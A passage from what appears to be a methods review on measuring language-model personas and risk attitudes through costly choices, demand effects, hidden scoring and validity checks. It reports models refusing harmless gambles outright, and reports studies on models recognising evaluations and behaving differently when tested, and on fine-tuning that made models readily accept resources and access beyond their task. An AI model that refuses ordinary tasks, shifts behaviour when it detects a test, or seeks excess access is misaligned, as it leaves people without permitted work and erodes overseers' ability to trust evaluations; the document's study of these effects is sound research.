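The experiment measured the certainty equivalent. In one version, a model chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. These tokens are a made-up currency, not units of text. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model picks each option half the time, so it is an indifference price for avoiding risk.

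The gamble yields 10 tokens on average. A model that accepts 8 sure tokens gives up 2 tokens on average to avoid the risk, which makes it risk-averse. A model that turns down 12 sure tokens to gamble is risk-seeking. The offers rose in whole tokens, so a model that gambled when offered 9 and took the sure amount when offered 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.5. Values near 9.5 therefore count as neutral here.

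Mikaelson and colleagues first checked whether irrelevant changes affected the results. They repeated each choice 50 times, reordered the options, rewrote the prompt, and added sentences saying, for example, that the tokens were real or that they had no use. They define sampling stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so a larger number means more variation. Claude Opus 5 had 0.312, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 all had 0.034 or less. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four models in this test, although the text of the paper describes it as substantially more stable than the other three.

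The added sentences changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to 0.9 tokens and hardly affected the other three models. This is some evidence that telling those three models the tokens are real makes little difference. However, the comparison leaves out the 20% of results that varied most, which could include some of the sentences about stakes.

Larger sums of money made several models more cautious. In another test, the gamble paid either half its average value or one and a half times that value, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the average to avoid the risk when the average was $10, and about 24% when it was $10 million. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure rose from about 5% to 15%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all amounts.

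Becoming more cautious as the sums grow can be reasonable, unlike becoming more cautious because the units changed. A person who would risk $5 might sensibly refuse to risk $5 million, because a second $5 million is usually worth less to them than the first. But a test that uses only small sums will still give a poor estimate of how cautious the model is with large ones.

In the next experiment, the tokens from the model's choices went to the model itself, a human or another AI. The tokens had no stated use. Five of the nine models treated at least two of these recipients differently, and the table gives their certainty equivalents.

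| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious for a human. The prompt asked the model to estimate what the human would prefer, so these results may reflect its beliefs about people more than any caution of its own. Tests of a cautious persona should therefore keep the recipient the same with and without the persona. Otherwise, the effect of changing "your tokens" to "the user's tokens" could be mistaken for an effect of the persona.

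Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that their final number of tokens would determine a reward. When the model chose for itself or another AI, more tokens would bring either more GPU cores (the processors that run AI models) or stronger steering of the recipient's future answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. When it chose for a human, each token would be worth $10. The researchers didn't deliver any of these rewards or try to convince the models that they would.

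Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain token game, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol had at least one reliable change. Only two changes were larger than one token, both in Opus 5 when the reward was steering. When Opus 5 chose for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens for GPU cores and 1.06 for steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to either reward but became more cautious when a human would receive money.

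Naming a consequence can therefore change a model's choices, but this doesn't show that the model treats it as a real gain or loss. A prompt about aligned behaviour may lead to more cautious choices simply because it resembles text in which caution is the right answer. The comparison also depends on the baseline. When Mikaelson and colleagues used Opus 5's choices in bare numerical gambles as the baseline, its results in the token game differed by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that these contexts had no effect on it.

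### Realistic stories are still hypothetical

Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 short scenarios to move beyond abstract gambles. Six are about human concerns such as medicine and farming, and seven are about AI systems. In one scenario, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a guaranteed return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%.

Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the pension fund scenario. In its explanations, Opus 5 acknowledged that the risky fund had the higher average return but pointed out that a shortfall could harm retired teachers.

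The extra detail gave the model new reasons for its choice, such as a fund manager's legal duties, but it didn't make the outcome any more real, since no fund existed and no teacher could lose a pension. Comparing a model's choices in an abstract gamble and a realistic story therefore isn't equivalent to comparing people's choices in hypothetical and paid games. The Italian students played nearly the same game twice, with money added the second time, whereas a model that reads a more detailed story is solving a different problem.

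A researcher can also wrongly assume that a model sees making fewer decisions without human review as a loss. In another scenario, the model chooses how many of every 100 decisions it may make without review, either a guaranteed 14 or an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. In one run, Opus 5 took the guaranteed 14, explaining that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, offered a guaranteed 34, calculated the average of 45 and took the gamble.

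If Opus 5's explanation is accurate, the model gave up nothing of value to it, and its choice isn't evidence of risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not give the actual reason for its choice, but the explanation is still a reason to doubt the scoring's assumption that more autonomy is better for the model. A researcher could test that assumption by offering the model a risk-free choice between 14 and 45 independent decisions. If the model takes 14, autonomy can't serve as the payoff.

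A clear statement of what would happen in the worst case seemed to help more than any other detail. In some scenarios a poor result was just a lower number, such as less revenue, while in others it had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Changes in wording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale in three scenarios of the first type, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 in three of the second. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a definite consequence leads the model to adopt one rule and stick to it. That makes its choices more predictable, but if the rule is never to risk closing the bridge, increasing what the model must give up to avoid that risk won't reveal a trade-off.

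Newer models may respond less to scenarios in general. Among 21 combinations of scenarios and token games, the scenario changed the results in 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. In newer models from the same families, it changed the results in at most one. If a model just calculates the expected value and chooses accordingly, its choice shows that it can do the calculation but is little evidence of how it would treat a loss.

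Describing a stake can also make a model refuse to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so often. It refused every time it had to choose for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% when the sure option came first. Such a large effect from the order of the options suggests that the model was reacting to the text rather than to what it stood to lose. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused the same prompts.

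### What stated stakes can support

A researcher who uses only stated stakes can still measure how a persona changes a trade-off between described outcomes. If a generous persona raises the indifference price in the search task while the recipient and the size of the numbers stay the same, the researcher can claim that this persona makes the model give up more stated points in this prompt. A similar effect at several scales and with several wordings would support a broader claim about choices between stated outcomes.

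A test can predict what an agent will do with a company account only if the agent's choices have consequences within the test. A purchasing agent with a cautious persona might turn down a risky supplier in a written scenario, but it may not do so when it has to finish an order, the safe supplier is slow and every payment reduces its remaining budget. A developer can simulate this without spending money, provided the software updates the budget and a bad purchase makes the order harder to complete. If the same model without the persona doesn't try to avoid losing budget, the budget isn't much of a stake.

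The same approach makes rewards such as computing power easier to test. A researcher can take away some of the model's remaining tool calls or shorten the time it has for its current assignment, instead of promising it GPU cores after the conversation. The loss can then affect the model's work before the run ends. Such a test supports claims about how the model uses resources during a task, but not about whether it wants to keep them afterwards.

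A researcher could test whether stated stakes are a good enough substitute by running the search task in two versions. In one, the model reads that giving away 20 searches will leave its report incomplete, and the run ends once it has chosen. In the other, it can give searches away through a tool and must write the report with whatever is left. Each version would need runs with and without the persona, in separate conversations, and several assignments that require different numbers of searches. If the persona changes the choices by a similar amount in both versions, the shorter written one may be adequate for similar tasks. If the persona has an effect only in the written version, it has changed the model's stated choices but not how the model uses its searches.

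## Hiding what is scored

A generous answer is harder to give when it hurts the model's own work, but the model can still work out which answer the researcher is looking for. In the search task, a researcher might tell the model that another agent has asked for 20 searches, then ask how many it will share. The question is clearly about generosity, and a model that recognises this may hand over the searches because the test seems to call for it, even if its own report suffers. Its indifference price would rise, but the same model might keep its searches in ordinary work, when such a request arrives among many others and nobody appears to be testing it.

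Hidden scoring is meant to rule out this explanation. The researcher scores the trait from the model's actions without telling the model which trait is being scored or which actions count.

### Demand effects and social desirability

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. Martin Orne's 1962 paper *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what an experiment is about. A demand effect occurs when participants change their behaviour to fit what they think the researcher wants. Socially desirable responding is the tendency to choose answers that other people will approve of over answers that are true. Delroy Paulhus traced the history of the concept in a 2002 chapter of that name.

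A demand effect requires a guess about the experiment, while social desirability requires only knowing what people admire. Both push towards giving when the persona is generous, but they conflict when it is selfish, because keeping everything seems to be the expected response and people still approve of sharing.

If a pull towards approved answers adds the same amount to the generous option with and without the persona, it raises both indifference prices equally and cancels out of their difference, b/k. But a demand effect that arises because the persona indicates what the researcher wants is present only in the persona condition, so it becomes part of b and looks like a trait.

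Models can give the answers that look good when instructed to. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 synthetic personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered a questionnaire twice as each persona, once as honestly as possible and once to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the personas scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness under the second instruction, and lower on neuroticism. The shift was statistically significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait, and about as large as the shift in people told to fake their answers.

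Those models were told to impress, so the experiment doesn't show how much they flatter themselves without being told to. There is some evidence that they do. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes research in which models avoided claiming less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which models gave more in the dictator game when told that a third party would observe their choice.

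*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on demand effects. Bose reran classic psychology experiments on language models. Half of the prompts named the experiment, and the other half presented the same task as routine. In the conformity experiment, five scripted agents gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines before the model answered. In the framing experiment, the model chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. The sunk-cost experiment tested whether money already spent would make the model continue a failing project. Bose also wrote a version of each task with invented content. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona.

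| Measure | Content | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity with the wrong answer | Textbook | 0% | 83% |
| Conformity with the wrong answer | Invented | 0% | 39% |
| Extra choices of the sure option when framed as a gain | Textbook | 2 points | 62 points |
| Extra choices of the sure option when framed as a gain | Invented | 2 points | 79 points |
| Extra choices to continue after spending money | Either | 0 points | 0 points |

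When the model conformed, it sometimes gave the correct length and then switched to the group's answer, so it hadn't always misjudged the lines. It produced the famous result only when the prompt named the experiment. However, two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt, and naming the sunk-cost experiment had no effect. Bose ran every experiment except conformity on a single model, and acknowledges that the phrase "conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction to conform. Giving the model the wrong experiment's name would help settle this, but Bose hasn't tried it yet.

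Including the expected result in a prompt doesn't always lead a model to produce it. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), GLM-5.3 received its own prediction of what a study should find before it simulated the participants. Its score for reproducing human effects rose only from 0.453 to 0.520. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model has acted on a visible cue, but needs a version of the task without the cue to rule that out.

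### Six ways to conceal the trait

The easiest step is to **leave the trait word out of the task**, so that a model can't pass just by matching that word to its persona. The situation may still reveal the trait, since a colleague's plea for help tests helpfulness however it is worded. Open questions reduced several of Personascope's effects, but they have the same weakness.

One check is to show the finished task to the same model in a new conversation and ask what it measures. If the model can't tell when asked, it probably didn't work it out during the task. A correct answer is less informative, because it doesn't show what the model recognised while doing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the same point about asking models whether a prompt was a test.

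A researcher can also **give the task another declared aim**. In the search task, the prompt could ask for a good report on the history of canals, with the request to share searches arriving halfway through, between a note about the deadline and a question about formatting. Sharing is then one of many things the model has to handle. But the declared aim can itself determine whether the model shares. If the prompt says that the exercise is about using searches efficiently, a model that keeps its searches may only be following instructions.

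The stated purpose can affect whether the model takes part. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two groups, and it often refused when it had no persona. Naming the study raised refusals from 14% to 24% when the groups were based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19% to 10% when a coin toss had assigned people to groups with nonsense names. Bose suggests that in the coin-toss case the name made it clearer that the exercise was harmless. The stated purpose should at least be the same with and without the persona.

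**Pairing statements of similar desirability** addresses social desirability. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 questionnaire statements from 1 to 9. They then selected 30 pairs of statements that concerned different traits but had ratings at most 0.18 apart. The model had to choose the more accurate statement in each pair, so it could no longer agree with everything admirable. With these pairs, the instruction to make a good impression had a significant effect in only 4 of the 45 combinations.

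The matched pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles less well than the rating scales did, although most correlations stayed above 0.50. Some of that loss may come from collecting 30 answers instead of 60. The profiles were still recoverable, which also shows a limit of the method. Pairing equally admirable statements stops a model from simply choosing the more admirable one, but it can still choose the one that fits its persona.

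In a choice task, the researcher can give both options a respectable reason. The model might hand over searches so that a colleague meets a deadline, or keep them so that its own client gets a complete report. But keeping the searches may then reflect conscientiousness rather than selfishness, and the researcher will need several scenarios with different competing reasons to tell the two apart.

A warm explanation might raise the score when an LLM judge reads the answer, but it can't when the researcher discards the prose and scores only **logged actions**, in this case by counting the searches transferred. The model can still guess the purpose of the test. A log can also be misleading without the accompanying text, because a model transfers no searches whether it refuses the whole task, misuses the transfer tool or decides to keep them.

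Bose's software first counted refusals in the group experiment as unreadable answers, because the model typed curly apostrophes and the program matched only straight ones. This hid the main finding. In the named Klee and Kandinsky version, the model refused 24% of the time without a persona but only about 2% of the time with either an agreeable or a disagreeable one. If Bose had dropped the refusals, the comparison would have been between nearly all the answers with a persona and about three-quarters of those without. It is better to use the model's prose to diagnose such cases and leave it out of the score.

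Running the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions keeps the model from reading its own self-description just before it chooses. In Kocielnik and colleagues' results for sycophancy, the link between questionnaire answers and task behaviour disappeared when the sessions were separate. Separation doesn't help if the same revealing system prompt opens both sessions. Giving each cost level its own session may also help, since a model that sees the same request at 4, 8 and 12 points can infer that the researcher is varying the cost.

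Finally, **renaming and restructuring a famous game** makes it harder for the model to recall published results. A dictator game with 100 units to divide is easy to recognise, and its typical outcomes appear in many articles. Bose's invented versions show that familiar content can make a large difference. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on the textbook task and 4% on one with invented strings of symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 97% to 86%.

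The first result looks like recall of a particular experiment, but the new task was also harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% on it even with no group to follow. Changing the content can also change what a task measures. In Bose's test of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when asked about real quantities and almost copied it when asked about invented ones. The model had nothing else to go on for an invented quantity, so copying the number may have been sensible. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which the story around a game dramatically changed how models played it, even when the payoffs stayed the same. Using several new stories is therefore safer than using one, because a persona effect that appears in only one story may be caused by that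 story.

### What a persona prompt gives away

These methods change the task, but a persona prompt such as "You are a generous colleague" still names the trait before the task starts. Bose's agreeable persona, described as someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", comes close to telling the model to go along with a group. In a further experiment, another agent either did or didn't do the model an unrequested favour, then asked for something costly in return. The agreeable persona agreed every time and the disagreeable one almost never did, regardless of the favour.

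An instruction to be cooperative would produce the same result, although this looks like a sacrifice that follows the persona perfectly. The choices are also too uniform to estimate an indifference price. Bose treats all the persona results as effects of two particular sentences, not as evidence of agreeableness.

With a prompted persona, the researcher can hide only which action counts. In the canal report, the prompt tells the model to be generous but doesn't say that anyone will count its searches. If the model writes warm messages and transfers nothing, the persona affected only the parts of the task that looked like a performance. If it transfers searches that it needs, the persona also affected a decision that the prompt didn't mark as important. The model may still be consistently obeying the word "generous", and hidden scoring can't distinguish that from a trait.

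Training can give a model a tendency without any instruction to show it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested the models on other behaviour, including whether they would accept offers of resources or access beyond what their task required. Llama 3.1 8B declined such offers about 31 percentage points less often after training on only harmful advice than after training on correct advice. Neither the medical examples nor the test prompt contained an instruction to be self-interested, so obedience to a persona's wording can't explain the change.

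This is better evidence of a general tendency, but it doesn't establish trait-valid behaviour, because the models were answering questions in a chat and lost nothing by declining. The result also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. For Qwen3.5-9B, training on advice that was three-quarters harmful lowered the rate by about 30 points with reasoning off and by about 1 point with it on. A trained persona that seems absent under one setting may appear under the other, so Kaplan recommends testing both. Training also doesn't guarantee that the scored trait stays hidden. If the training examples describe the character as generous, the model may have learned the description along with the behaviour.

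### When the model recognises a test

Even a model that can't tell which trait is at issue may realise that it is being tested. This ability to tell a test from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model with a generous persona might give more searches away because someone seems to be watching, keep them because the other agent probably doesn't exist, or give them away freely because the report doesn't matter. A model with a cautious persona could take risks with an obviously fictional company account that it would avoid with a real one.

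Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use, then asked them about where each came from. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

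These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously, if the models answer honestly, and acknowledge that asking about tests may itself prompt the idea of being tested. Their results also depended on how they measured. The questions that worked best for one model sometimes worked much worse for another, and 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations came from which model had written the transcript.

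Measures that don't rely on asking the model can disagree with each other. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared two of them on six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. The first was a probe of the models' activations. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They then checked which end of that direction other prompts lay towards. For the second measure, GPT-5.4 read the models' responses and scored how clearly each one showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3.

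At its best layer, the probe separated real users' prompts from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The written responses showed almost no sign of this, with at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses scoring 0. Across individual prompts, the absolute correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least as well.

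Researchers could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that a model was unaware of being tested because its reasoning doesn't mention it. The probe isn't a reliable substitute for searching the reasoning. At some layers it performed worse than chance, and it may have picked up differences in topic, style and length between benchmark questions and casual conversations. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make it unlikely that it mainly picked up these differences, but they didn't test it on benchmark and real prompts matched in the same way. When they pushed the activations towards the evaluation end of the direction, three of the four models they tried more often wrote about being tested, so the direction is at least related to what models express. None of this shows whether a model that recognises a test chooses differently.

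Kaplan looked for such a connection and didn't find one. Two LLM judges rated the test questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. But among the 30 questions about self-interest, answers to the ones that looked most like tests changed no more after harmful training than answers to the others. Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of a Qwen model that hadn't had the harmful training. On 75% of questions the model mentioned being tested, yet its answers about self-interest moved by less than 1 point. These models are small, and nobody trained them to conceal their tendencies, so larger models could behave differently.

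In a persona experiment, a model's awareness of being tested mostly cancels out if it has the same effect in both conditions, as does social desirability. But a persona can bias the comparison by making the prompt look more like a test. Giving the comparison condition a neutral system prompt of similar length and style would reduce this difference, and the researcher can ask a separate model to rate how test-like both versions look.

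### What concealment costs

A model has to assume more when the prompt explains less. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and consider 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the usual price. Each prompt gave one price and didn't mention an experiment. When they asked the model to fill in other details, a higher current price led it to assume that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products were also more expensive. Simulated demand rose and then fell as the price went up, whereas about 1,000 human participants became steadily less willing to buy.

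The same could happen in the search task. A model told that it will lose 16 points by sharing, instead of 4, may infer that the other agent's need is more urgent. It would then give away more searches at high point losses than its generosity alone would explain, and the estimated indifference price would be too high.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experimental design, which improved the match with human behaviour in every model they tested. That suits their aim of predicting what people do, but a trait test that explains its design brings back the demand effect. A compromise is to state the facts that the model would otherwise invent, such as how many searches each report needs and when the other agent's work is due, and to keep them the same at every cost level. But Gui and Toubia also found that mentioning a detail in a prompt can give it more weight in the decision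 than it would have in real life.

Concealed tests also produce data slowly. A questionnaire collects dozens of ratings in one conversation, while the canal report might contain a single scored decision. Estimating the share of generous choices to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 runs, so testing six costs with and without the persona would require about 1,200 reports. Adding scenarios helps more than rewording one scenario many times. In Kaplan's data, similarity between answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 300 replies could be worth only 100 independent ones.

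A hidden score is harder for other researchers to check. They need the scenario, the scoring rule and the logs to judge whether the transferred searches measure generosity, or whether the model understood that it could refuse. But once these are public, later models may learn them in training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models that learn about evaluations this way may score as safer, even when they never mention a test. Bose released all the prompts and 41,904 logged trials, so anyone can check the results, but those exact tasks are less useful for testing future models. A researcher could publish one complete set of scenarios with its logs and give a second set, built to the same rules, to an independent group to run on new models.

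## Checking that a costly choice reflects the trait

Suppose the model with the generous persona hands over searches it needs for its canal report, while the same model without the persona keeps them, and nothing in the task pointed to generosity. Several things other than a generous trait could still produce this result.

| Rival explanation | What may be happening in the search task | Control |
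|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the persona instruction | The model treats the word "generous" as an order | Train the persona in without an instruction, and test choices the wording doesn't cover |
| Expected-value arithmetic | The model calculates that sharing pays | Set the payoffs so that the calculation favours keeping the searches |
| Failure to understand the payoffs | The model doesn't realise that its report will suffer | Change the payoffs and see whether its choices change |
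| Refusal habits from safety training | The model avoids one option because it resembles something forbidden | Count refusals separately, and make the generous option an action in some scenarios and inaction in others |
| Recall of a known experiment | The model repeats a published result | Change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is a poor one |
| Answer format | The model prefers whichever option comes first | Swap the order and the labels |

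Obedience is the hardest explanation to rule out for a prompted persona, because the prompt is an instruction. An order to share searches would affect only searches, so a researcher can test for it by checking whether the model also takes the dull half of a shared job. But a model told to be generous might do both because it is following that instruction. Training the persona through examples of choices, as Buchanan and Foster did with attitudes to risk, removes the instruction from the prompt.

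Comparing the options' average payoffs matters most when the trait is caution, because newer models often just pick the option with the higher average. They can therefore look bold or cautious depending on which option the researcher made more valuable. In the search task, sharing may benefit the model if the other agent could help it in return. Ending that agent's involvement after the transfer removes this reason to share.

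Safety training can favour one option too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites experiments on moral decisions in which models trained on human feedback had an omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) of 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. A model with this bias would seem cautious when the cautious choice is to leave a file alone, but careless when it is to make a backup first. A test of a cautious persona therefore needs both kinds of scenario.

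### Choices that ignore the payoffs

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested for several of these explanations in 12 open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. One test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in an altered version the player who rejected received 40 points. Bin Tareaf showed every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both versions.

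In the altered game, a player who wants the most points should reject anything below 40. The only model with special training in reasoning came close to doing this, rejecting offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepting 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting the offer. This suggests that it wasn't weighing the payoffs, though someone who saw only the normal game might have called it forgiving or agreeable.

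Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 in the altered game but accepted 33 and 37, even though it could have had 40. People often start to reject offers at about a third of the total, so Bin Tareaf concludes that the model had memorised the human boundary. That is plausible, but a memorised boundary should also have appeared in the normal game, where the model showed no clear boundary. The model may instead have only partly accounted for the new payoffs.

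A persona can also change how much a model takes the payoffs into account. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, agents earned points by settling on the same name for something. Llama 3.1 agents never agreed in their standard form and always did with a self-interested persona. Self-interest gives a player a reason to match, so the persona may have made the model more responsive to the reward. If a generous persona had the opposite effect in the search task, the model would give more away because it was no longer taking into account what its report needed. The researcher should therefore run the comprehension check both with and without the persona.

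Prompt formatting had a large effect on a few models. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Presenting the persona in a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to a shared pool by 21 percentage points. Overall, changes to presentation alone had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 when Bin Tareaf changed the content of the prompt or the set-up of the game. But a researcher can't tell in advance which models will react, so every persona experiment needs to test the answer options in both orders.

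### Four checks on a trait score

Each control deals with one explanation. Psychologists also have more general checks, which compare a test's scores with other scores:

- **Retest reliability:** the test gives similar scores when the same model takes it again.
- **Parallel forms:** it gives similar scores in different words, with the same choices and payoffs.
- **Convergent validity:** its scores agree with other measures of the same trait.
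- **Discriminant validity:** its scores don't agree closely with measures of something else.

The table below uses invented data to show how four generosity tests might perform. The scores come from 60 combinations of models and personas, because calculating a correlation requires cases that differ. The last row uses a measure of how readily a model does pointless things when asked, such as renaming a file and then changing it back.

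| Correlation with | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same test a week later | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| The same test in new words | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| A different generosity task | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Compliance with pointless requests | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Test 1 passes all four checks. Test 2 gives stable scores, but only in one wording, so it fails on parallel forms and convergent validity. Test 3 fails on discriminant validity. Its scores correlate with another generosity task but correlate more strongly with compliance, so it probably measures a willingness to do whatever is asked. Test 4 fails the retest. Its low correlation with compliance isn't evidence of discriminant validity, because a score that is mostly noise correlates weakly with everything.

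Low reliability limits every other result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a test's highest observable correlation with a perfectly reliable measure is the square root of its own retest reliability. Test 4's limit is therefore √0.20, or about 0.45. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, behaviour in the card game correlated at 0.41 between the shared and separate sessions. If we treat this as a rough retest, no questionnaire could have correlated with that behaviour at more than about 0.64. The true limit may be higher, because the two sessions weren't exact repeats.

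*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that retesting a model is still necessary at a temperature of 0, since small numerical differences and unannounced model updates can change the answers. Retesting can also mislead, because some providers store responses and return the stored copy when a prompt is repeated. The test would then seem perfectly reliable even though the model had answered only once.

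Parallel forms are a particular problem for generosity. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote each of seven economic games in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. They used some of the wordings to fit a formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, then compared it with a formula fitted to a new wording. Their measure runs from 0, when the two formulas give the same results, to 1, the largest possible difference.

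The average difference was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.46 for contributions to a shared pool, 0.48 for the ultimatum game, and 0.53 for both the dictator game and the trust game. So in the games used to measure generosity and trust, results from one wording are especially poor at predicting results from another. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a generous person might treat a colleague and a stranger differently for the same payoffs. The measure also gives a worst case, and most of the models were small.

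A caution test built from gambles can pass the parallel-forms check because the model does the same calculation each time, not because it is cautious. This could explain the good result for lotteries. Dong and colleagues found that the models wrote about expected value and risk when reasoning through some tasks, and about fairness and cooperation in others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average difference across all games from 0.37 to 0.33, but increased it in the ultimatum game.

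Convergent validity is easy to achieve between text-only measures. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) reports that two measures of its simulated agents' personalities agreed, and treats this as a sign of internal consistency because the same underlying model produced both. Such agreement doesn't show that the personality would affect a choice.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, show how misleading questionnaires can be. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Rewording the statements changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the answer scale had a larger effect, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Sexism and racism scores were positively correlated (0.47), as theory predicts, but with so few models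 the correlation is barely distinguishable from chance.

Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters and recommend neighbourhoods to live in. The models with the lowest sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in these tasks, possibly because a blunt statement about women triggers safety training and a request for a reference letter doesn't. Whatever the reason, a convergent check on a trait test should include at least one task in which the model makes a choice.

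### ActTraitBench in detail

Unusually, ActTraitBench has convergent and discriminant evidence for its choices, though only from people. Each of its 11 situations targets one facet of a Big Five trait, such as trust or compassion within agreeableness. Yang and colleagues had usable data from 94 people for nine situations and from 47 for the other two, which participants had seen in different versions. When the situations were combined by trait, decisions correlated at 0.38 to 0.56 with the questionnaire score for the same trait, and mostly much less with scores for the other four. The remaining correlations across traits resemble those between the questionnaire traits themselves. Each facet has only one situation, so its results can't be compared with those from a parallel form.

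In one situation, the model is buying a plain metal cup for its desk and can spend extra points on an "Artistic Upgrade Pack" that doesn't make the cup work any better. It first gives the number of extra points it would spend, then explains its reasons in response to a second prompt. The decision is supposed to measure aesthetic sensitivity, although the points are hypothetical.

The judge's scores from 1 to 5 may bunch together differently from people's questionnaire scores, so Yang and colleagues convert them by quantile mapping:

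1. They take the judge's scores for a facet and find what share is below the score in question, and what share is at or below it.
2. They find the same two positions in the human questionnaire scores for that facet.
3. They replace the judge's score with the average of the human scores between those positions.

For example, if 40% of the judge's compassion scores are below 4 and 80% are 4 or below, a 4 becomes the average of the human scores between the 40th and 80th percentiles.

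They then compare the converted decision scores, D, with the questionnaire scores, K, on all five traits (E, A, C, N and O):

gap = [(K_E − D_E)² + (K_A − D_A)² + (K_C − D_C)² + (K_N − D_N)² + (K_O − D_O)²] / 5

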